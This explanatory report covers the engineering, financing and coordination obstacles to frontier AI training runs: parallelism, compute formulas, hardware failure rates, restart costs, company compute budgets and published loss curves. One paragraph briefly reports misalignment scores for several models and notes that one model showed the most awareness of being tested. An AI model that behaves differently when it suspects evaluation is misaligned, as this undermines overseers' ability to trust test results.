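# Obstacles to training frontier AI models at very large compute scale: engineering, financing and research coordination

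## What a large training run is and what it needs

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. The companies that build the most capable models train them on tens of thousands of accelerators working in step for weeks or months. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind that produces one model's weights. Its size is its compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

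Training runs have grown quickly. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and later models were trained on between 100,000 and 200,000. These figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's own work at the larger scale. Going further is hard for technical, financial and organisational reasons, most of which stem from how a run works.

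### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text, and often images and other data. The data is cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer to each prediction is the token that comes next.

In the later reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program. A checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Actual recipes include several smaller stages between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a small model with a fully public recipe, lists pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, further training on selected scientific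 and reasoning data, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and then reinforcement learning.

Pretraining affects what later reinforcement learning can achieve. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers gave an existing model, Kimi K2.5, extra pretraining, mostly on code, before starting reinforcement learning on programming tasks. To check that this was worth the compute, they gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining and found that the gains carried over into its results after reinforcement learning.

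The two stages also use a cluster differently. Pretraining data exist before the run starts, but reinforcement learning has to generate much of its data during the run, so the cluster must do inference (running the model to produce output) as well as training.

### One training step

A long run repeats the same step hundreds of thousands of times, each time on a new batch of data. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online book about training on GPU clusters, reports recent batch sizes of roughly 4 to 60 million tokens.

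A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model processes the batch layer by layer and produces predictions. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong they are. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse and calculates, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These values together are the gradient. On a cluster, different chips process different parts of the batch, so they then exchange and combine their gradients. Finally, a rule called the optimiser uses the combined gradient to update each parameter, moving it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. On Meta's cluster of nearly 100,000 GPUs, the whole cycle took about 20 seconds.

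Many machines can train one model by exchanging gradients. Averaging the gradients from all parts of a batch gives the same result, apart from rounding, as processing the whole batch on a single chip large enough to hold it. Every copy of the model can therefore make the same update and stay identical. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. Each participant contributes its own gradient and receives the total.

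In synchronous training, which Salpekar and colleagues describe as the norm for large systems, all accelerators must finish a step before any can begin the next, so the faster ones wait for the slowest. In the usual form, a broken chip stops the whole job, which then has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of training.

A checkpoint contains the model's weights, the optimiser's stored values, the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data, according to *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory. For a model of only 20 billion parameters, this came to 232 gigabytes. Meta saved a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step.

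### Splitting a model across chips

Using many chips speeds up training, but a large model also requires them because it doesn't fit in one chip's memory. In the common arrangement that Hugging Face describes, each parameter takes 16 bytes during training: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A model of 405 billion parameters then needs 6,480 gigabytes. An H100, the NVIDIA GPU in many of the clusters built since 2023, has 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes 81 chips, with no room for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, counts only 10 bytes per parameter and still finds that a 96-gigabyte TPU can hold only about 9 billion parameters.

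Engineers divide the work in four main ways.

Data parallelism splits each batch among replicas, which are groups of accelerators that each hold a full copy of the model. Each replica runs the forward and backward passes on its share of the data, and an all-reduce then combines the gradients. Adding replicas usually means using a larger batch. Beyond a certain amount of data per step, called the critical batch size, enlarging the batch speeds up learning very little, so the extra replicas are mostly wasted.

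Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside a layer across several chips, so that they share one multiplication. The chips must combine their partial results in every layer before the next operation can start. Hugging Face measured a sharp drop in speed when the group grew beyond the 8 GPUs of a single server.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth into stages, with one set of chips holding the first block of layers, another set the next, and so on. The batch passes through in small portions, and only the activations at each boundary have to travel between stages. Some chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. In a simple schedule with p stages and m portions, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the working time, so 8 stages and 32 portions add about 22%.

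Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to just a few. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens must be sent to the chips that hold their experts. *Charon* (2026), a paper on simulating training clusters, lists two sources of overhead: routing the tokens and keeping the experts evenly loaded.

Large runs combine these methods. A common layout uses tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between servers. Many systems also shard their data parallelism. Each chip then stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimiser values, and collects the other slices when a calculation requires them (*DynaTrain*, 2026). Meta's large test used 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s, or 98,304 chips. The chips within each replica used sharding, tensor parallelism, pipeline parallelism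 and a method for splitting long texts, and the replicas then exchanged gradients with one another. A chip in such a system belongs to several groups, and a delay in any of them can hold it up.

### How much compute a run delivers

Two percentages describe how well a cluster is performing. One is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves while it is working. Time spent moving data, waiting for other chips or idling in pipeline gaps lowers it. Papers usually report it as MFU ("model FLOPs utilization"), which counts only the operations the model strictly requires and so excludes recalculating activations to save memory. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the research group's methods, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and Meta's system reached about 450 trillion per chip, or roughly 45%.

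Effective training time, which engineers also call goodput, is the share of a run's clock time spent making progress. Breakdowns and restarts lower it. A cluster, such as Meta's, can have respectable utilisation but poor effective training time. Salpekar and colleagues used the failure rate and restart time to calculate that ordinary synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs would make progress only 44% of the time. Their alternative, which restarts only the faulty replica while the others continue, raised the figure to 80% and left utilisation unchanged when the system was working.

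Both belong in the formula for a run's compute:

**compute = accelerators × achieved FLOP per second × seconds × effective share of time**

The achieved speed is the peak speed multiplied by utilisation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what developers must do under the EU's AI Act, some of whose rules depend on training compute. Their annex calculates this compute by multiplying the number of chips, the duration of use, the peak speed and the average utilisation. This gives the correct total if the duration excludes stoppages. If the duration is calendar time, the result must also be multiplied by the fraction of that time the run was active.

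Meta's test was short, but if its 98,304 chips had each sustained 450 trillion FLOP per second for 90 days, their combined rate would have been 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Over 90 days (7.78 million seconds), that comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP before losses. A single H100 running at the same speed would take about 24,000 years. At 80% effective time, the total drops to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 44% to 1.5 × 10²⁶.

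A second rule gives the compute from the model and its data, with no knowledge of the hardware:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule leaves out the part of the arithmetic per token that grows with the length of the text, which is small for large models on texts of ordinary length.

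The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models because each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) covers a model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using the total parameter count by mistake would give a figure nine times too high. The chips still have to hold every parameter in memory, active or not.

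Put together, the two formulas turn lost time into lost training. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters, all of them active, on the cluster above for the same 90 days:

| Effective share of time | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens the model can train on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 29 trillion |
| 80% | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 23 trillion |
| 44% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 13 trillion |

The rule of 6 covers only tokens that the model learns from. Reinforcement learning also constantly generates tokens, and each one requires a forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Generating an attempt takes the same compute whether training keeps or discards it. The European Commission applies the same logic to private synthetic data, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Developers need not count failed experiments or evaluations, so the official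 figure for a model can be well below the total compute used to develop it.

### Engineering, financing and coordination

Larger training runs face engineering, financing and coordination obstacles. Engineering obstacles include faulty chips, slow networks, too little electricity, and software that breaks at a size nobody has tried before. Financing is difficult because someone must pay for the chips and buildings before anyone knows how much revenue the model will bring in. Coordination obstacles arise within the organisation, which has to commit compute and researchers to one project when other teams could use both.

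Many difficulties belong to more than one kind. When Meta's system loses a replica, the remaining ones train on less data per step, and the engineers needed to know whether this harms the finished model. They could run the full-scale test only once, and briefly, so they made a proper comparison on 256 GPUs with models of 3 billion active parameters. They acknowledge that those results may not hold at full scale. They also found two causes of unnecessary delay in the full-scale test, but had to postpone confirming the fixes until 100,000 GPUs were free for training again. These are engineering questions, but answering them depends on coordination, because each repeat of the test would take almost 100,000 chips away from other work.

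## The size of one run and a company's total compute

"AI compute" can mean the FLOP used in one training run, the compute a company uses in a year, the capacity of its largest site, or all the accelerators in the world. These quantities differ enormously in size and grow at different rates, so a figure for one is little help in estimating another.

The largest training run with a public compute estimate produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The trend is uncertain after early 2025 because Epoch has little data on closed models from that period.

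A company's total compute is much larger than the compute used in one run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the chips that a developer rents or uses, whoever owns them, and converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. Anthropic probably had a million or more. Google DeepMind's total could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Epoch AI is unsure how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

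Spending figures are more recent. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and the company has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the chips used when a cloud company sells access to Claude, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the chips used in such sales of its own models before 2026. Anthropic's spending therefore includes some chips that it may be unable to reassign to research.

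A single site is usually only part of a company's fleet, but its capacity limits a run unless the developer can split training between sites. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceX, which now owns xAI and in May 2026 was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents there. The nearest measure of growth is the computing power of the hardware used for frontier runs, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates is growing around 2.4-fold a year.

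Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were running, if installation takes three months. World computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than that, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies held a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled it yearly while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

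At Meta's training speed of 450 trillion FLOP per second per H100, Colossus 2 at its planned size could supply the compute used to train Grok 4 in about nine days. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do so in under eight days, and the world's working stock of AI chips in 19 hours. The largest known training run would have used only about 2% of the compute OpenAI's fleet could supply in a year.

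### Anthropic's runs and Anthropic's bill

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gave the losses of the company's models after pretraining. On the same day Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the remarks by IT之家, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them much less, including models that advanced the frontier. Citing a later clarification, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that these compute figures cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

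Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, according to the filing for its stock market listing, as reported in 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*.

At 450 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 62 million GPU-hours. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Dividing the full $15 billion by Colossus 1's capacity alone gives $5.71 per GPU-hour, which is too high because the contract also covers the Colossus 2 chips. At that rate, the run would cost about $350 million, or 3.6% of the quarter's spending.

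OpenAI's 2025 spending implies a lower price. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, while its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. For an average fleet of 1.05 million, that is $1.74 per GPU-hour. At that price the run would cost about $107 million, or 1.1% of Anthropic's quarter. Lost time raises both estimates, but not by much. If only 80% of clock time made progress, the higher one would be about $440 million.

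Anthropic could therefore have paid for between 28 and 92 such runs in one quarter. The rest of the money goes to serving customers, experiments and other work around a run. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. A fourfold rise in a company's spending is thus not evidence that its runs have grown fourfold.

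McCandlish's statement is about most models, counting small and large ones equally. Anthropic releases several sizes at a time, from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, so the largest could all exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without making the statement false. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than that, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. The models below that threshold would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

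Nesov's own numbers show how uncertain outside estimates are. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which works out to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the rule of 6. The revised guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both guesses are based partly on Anthropic's price for the model and its probable running cost, and modest changes in the assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters.

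The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, whose compute Anthropic has not disclosed. Some smaller models may also be good partly because of larger ones. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was trained partly on the output or predictions of the larger Mythos 5, which would have required paying to train Mythos 5 first.

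Anthropic's next run may be much larger. At the end of November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the two prices above, it would cost between $1.6 billion and $5.3 billion, or between a sixth and a half of the third quarter's compute spending.

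The disclosure also matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The published loss curves

Kaplan was answering *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's pretraining losses two weeks earlier. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. On this view, pretraining loss is the best single number for tracking progress, and he proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on it.

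*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss on a text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next in the text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token. An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732, which corresponds to about 48%.

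Kaplan sets the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives the values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
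| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within each company. The capability scores are more comparable, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

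Both curves steepen in 2026. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and a similar bend in Anthropic's separate data makes a pure artefact less likely.

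### The case for a very large run

The argument for a much larger run assumes that loss falls predictably as compute rises, that a lower loss yields a more capable model, and that no cheaper method gives the same gain. If all three assumptions are true, a developer who wants the best model has to keep making runs bigger.

The relation between loss and compute has the best support. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the loss as a power law in model size, data and compute, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In its simplest form, the law is loss = a × C^(−b), where C is compute and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would lower the loss by 11%, and another tenfold increase would lower the remaining loss by 11% again. Developers can use the law to forecast the result of a run before paying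 for it, but under the same law each improvement costs far more than the last.

The law also assumes a fixed training recipe, but the recipe changes along the published curves. They plot loss against date, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop in 2026 came from larger runs and how much from better data or algorithms. OpenAI did make GPT-4.5 larger, and its loss was lower than GPT-4o's. But by Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's other base models hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5, which belongs to the company's larger class of models, and Nesov takes this as a sign of a more efficient recipe.

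Whether lower loss makes a model more capable depends on post-training. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Kaplan uses this pair to argue against Pachocki's proposed limit on loss, which could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

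GPT-4.5 looks better beside GPT-4o, since neither had the heavy reinforcement learning of o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 had a larger pretraining run and scored 10 points higher. The pattern continues at Anthropic, where the November internal model has the lowest loss and the highest score. Lower loss therefore seems to help when the later training is comparable, but the gain from a given drop in loss varies. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much as its loss in 2026.

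The claim that no cheaper route exists is the weakest of the three, because reinforcement learning was one. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, which Epoch AI notes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

Better data and algorithms have also contributed to progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient over the period, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

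Scale still matters with these routes, however, because an efficiency gain multiplies whatever compute a developer has. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then reproduce Fable 5.0, but matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more compute. A rival with the same methods and a larger run would still be ahead.

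Some methods also work better in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶, so their results may understate how much newer recipes help a frontier model.

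Reinforcement learning may not be an equal substitute either. Anthropic gave four models of different sizes similar post-training and scored them for misaligned behaviour. The scores improved steadily with size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan suggests that a stronger pretrained model generalises better from alignment training, whereas heavy reinforcement learning amplifies any mistake in how its tasks reward the model. The evidence is preliminary, as Kaplan concedes, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

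The case for a very large run therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Scale provides gains that efficiency and reinforcement learning do not, but those two produced larger gains between 2023 and 2025. A developer deciding today has to compare the run with other uses of the same chips, including experiments that might make a later run cheaper. The power law is not enough for this comparison because it predicts only the results of the run itself.

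### Why runs cannot simply last longer

A developer without enough chips for a large run could, in principle, train for longer on the chips it has. Developers have been doing this to some extent. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

The obstacle is that a long run starts early, with old chips and old methods. A run that starts later can overtake it, as Epoch AI argued in its original analysis of the question. Suppose the model must be ready by a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run of L years commits to what was available at its start, so its effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for those improvements, is proportional to

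**L × e^(−gL)**

The first factor rises as the run gets longer, while the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier. Their product is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. This makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

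Moderate changes in run length make little difference. By the same formula, runs of six months and of a year both deliver about 94% of the maximum, though the longer one occupies the cluster for twice as long. A run of 18 months delivers only about 70%. Faster algorithmic progress, which lets Anthropic train strong models with modest compute, also makes the best run length shorter. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length would be about 4.6 months.

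On current trends, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. In a separate analysis of training hardware, it assumes a one-year limit and puts the date around 2029.

It is doubtful how far developers reason this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares the theory with the lengths of past runs. Those lengths are consistent with nearly all the theory's upper bounds, but they do not support its account of how researchers choose a length, and two of the theory's assumptions are false. The 8.6-month figure is therefore better treated as a rough ceiling than as a prediction.

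Developers can also reduce the trade-off. Epoch AI believes that developers can, with engineering effort, add new chips during a run. They can also resume pretraining an existing model with newer data. Nesov infers from the loss curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this. Developers can then keep training a model for longer than any one run lasts, although it retains many of its original design choices.

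Once training runs stop getting longer, the compute used in a run can keep growing at its old pace only if the amount of hardware it uses grows faster than before. Developers would have to build larger clusters more quickly or spread one run over several data centres. Either way, many more machines would have to work together.

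## Hardware failures and the time they cost

A single accelerator can work for years before it fails, but a synchronous run stops whenever any one of its chips, servers or cables fails. If each chip causes a stop once every 50,000 hours on average (almost six years), a run on 1,000 chips stops about every two days and a run on 100,000 stops every half hour. The total time lost also depends on how long the run takes to restart after each stop.

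### Calculating effective training time

Suppose failures come every T minutes on average and each one halts training for R minutes. In every interval of T minutes the run makes progress for only T − R, so

**effective share of time = 1 − R/T**

A failure every three hours with a nine-minute restart, for example, costs 5% of the time.

The full cost also includes the work done since the last checkpoint, which the run has to repeat. With checkpoints t minutes apart, a failure destroys t/2 minutes of work on average, because it is equally likely to come at any point between them. Saving a checkpoint may also hold up training for some time c. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, combine these costs in a formula. For a long job that does not have to queue for machines, it comes to

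**effective share ≈ [1 − (R + t/2)/T] ÷ (1 + c/t)**

More frequent checkpoints reduce the work repeated after a failure but increase the time spent saving. The interval that minimizes the total time lost is approximately t = √(2cT), where c is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and T is the average time between failures. If saving takes 2.5 seconds and failures come every three hours, the best interval is just under four minutes. The approximation holds only when a failure wastes much less time than T.

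The average time between failures, T, gets shorter as machines are added. Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of jobs on two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 A100 GPUs between them. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. For larger jobs, T was inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, as expected if machines fail independently. Extrapolating this trend gives 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for 131,072.

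Adding machines also makes R longer, because an ordinary restart involves all of them. Before training can resume, the GPUs have to set up their connections through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. Salpekar and colleagues found that this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, almost 12 times as long for six times as many GPUs, even in a version that Meta had modified to start faster. If R grew only in proportion to the cluster, doubling the cluster would still quadruple the lost share R/T, because R would double and T would halve.

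### From Llama 3 to 100,000 GPUs

The best-known record of failures comes from the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is one failure every 3.1 hours, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. With Epoch AI's estimates for the run of 2.5 seconds to save a checkpoint and five minutes to recover, the formula above gives an effective share of about 95%.

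Meta did as well on a later job with twice as many GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 95–97% effective training time on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 figures work out to 3.8. At eight GPUs per server, the later job stopped about every two and a half hours and lost roughly five to eight minutes each time. Hardware accounted for 78% of the interruptions:

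| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
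| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

The mix of failure causes changes as engineers fix problems. Faulty GPU arithmetic had been the top cause until Meta dealt with specific faults and began removing faulty GPUs more aggressively. PCIe problems, which were negligible in the previous version of the job, became the second-largest cause.

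The same approach works poorly at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues base their figure of 44% on 18 minutes between failures and a 10-minute restart, which leaves eight minutes of training in every 18. During a restart, returning all the GPUs to the scheduler and requesting them again can take five minutes, although keeping a few spare GPUs ready removes most of that delay. Connecting the GPUs takes the 200 seconds mentioned earlier. The machines must also start the training software, load the checkpoint and check their own health, which takes about as long on a large cluster as on a small one. The first training step can then take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load data in advance.

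The 44% figure is slightly too high because it leaves out repeated work. Meta's system normally saved a checkpoint every 33 minutes. At that interval, a run that trained for eight minutes at a time would usually fail before reaching the next checkpoint, so it would need much more frequent checkpoints to make any progress.

The 18-minute figure is harder to explain. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues do not say why interruptions would be almost three times as frequent as that. They attribute the 18-minute figure to estimates in one place and to production data in another.

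The 18-minute figure is consistent with the failure rate of an older Meta cluster. The busier of the two clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, equivalent to one about every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Neither paper draws this connection, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that 18 minutes is a plausible interval for real machines. The other cluster, built to the same design, had a rate of 2.34, and the busier cluster's rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the year as bugs came and went.

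The choice greatly affects the result. With 50 minutes between failures and the same 10-minute restart, ordinary synchronous training would have an effective share of 80% instead of 44%.

New chip designs can be much less reliable than the chips in either cluster. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a Microsoft Research training system that ran on accelerators early in their production life. It reports that jobs on more than 1,440 of them had a median of 2.67 hours between failures, less than Llama 3 had with 11 times as many chips. Many jobs failed within 20 minutes, before computation had begun, because some servers were already faulty. Testing servers before assigning them and automating repairs helped, and after a few months a job on 2,048 chips ran for more than 79 hours without a stop. A developer that moves to a new generation of chips may therefore have to regain the reliability it had with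 the old one.

### Restarting one replica instead of the whole cluster

Meta's method for handling failures, described by Salpekar and colleagues, relies on the replicas in data parallelism. When one of the 12 replicas in its large test failed, the other 11 still had everything they needed to continue, and the method let them do so. Ordinary synchronous training would have stopped them because its all-reduce requires a gradient from every replica.

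If a GPU in one replica dies during step 99, the other replicas detect the failure when their gradient exchange receives no reply for 60 seconds. By then, some GPUs may have completed the exchange while others have not, so one GPU in each surviving replica checks whether the rest of its replica finished. If they did, the replica applies the update and goes on to step 100. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats step 99, which is safe because its weights have not changed. A replica that falls a step behind catches up the same way as one returning from repair.

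The remaining replicas must then exchange gradients without the missing one. NCCL makes this difficult because it needs a fixed list of participants and controls communication from the GPUs, which are poorly suited to deciding which connections to drop or rebuild. Meta wrote a fault-tolerant all-reduce that makes those decisions on the servers' CPUs while the GPUs still move the data. It rebuilds the group in a few seconds and transfers data about as fast as NCCL. Only the exchange between replicas has to tolerate failures, since a failure inside a replica takes the whole replica down anyway.

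Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement GPU and restarts. Its problem is that the others keep moving. If it loads the weights from the end of step 99 while they train step 100, it will be a step behind when it finishes. In many replicated computer systems, a returning copy has to carry out all the work it missed, and the others may have to slow down for it. Training offers a shortcut. The returning replica loads the weights from step 99 during step 100 and then sends a gradient of zero:

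**total gradient = g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0**

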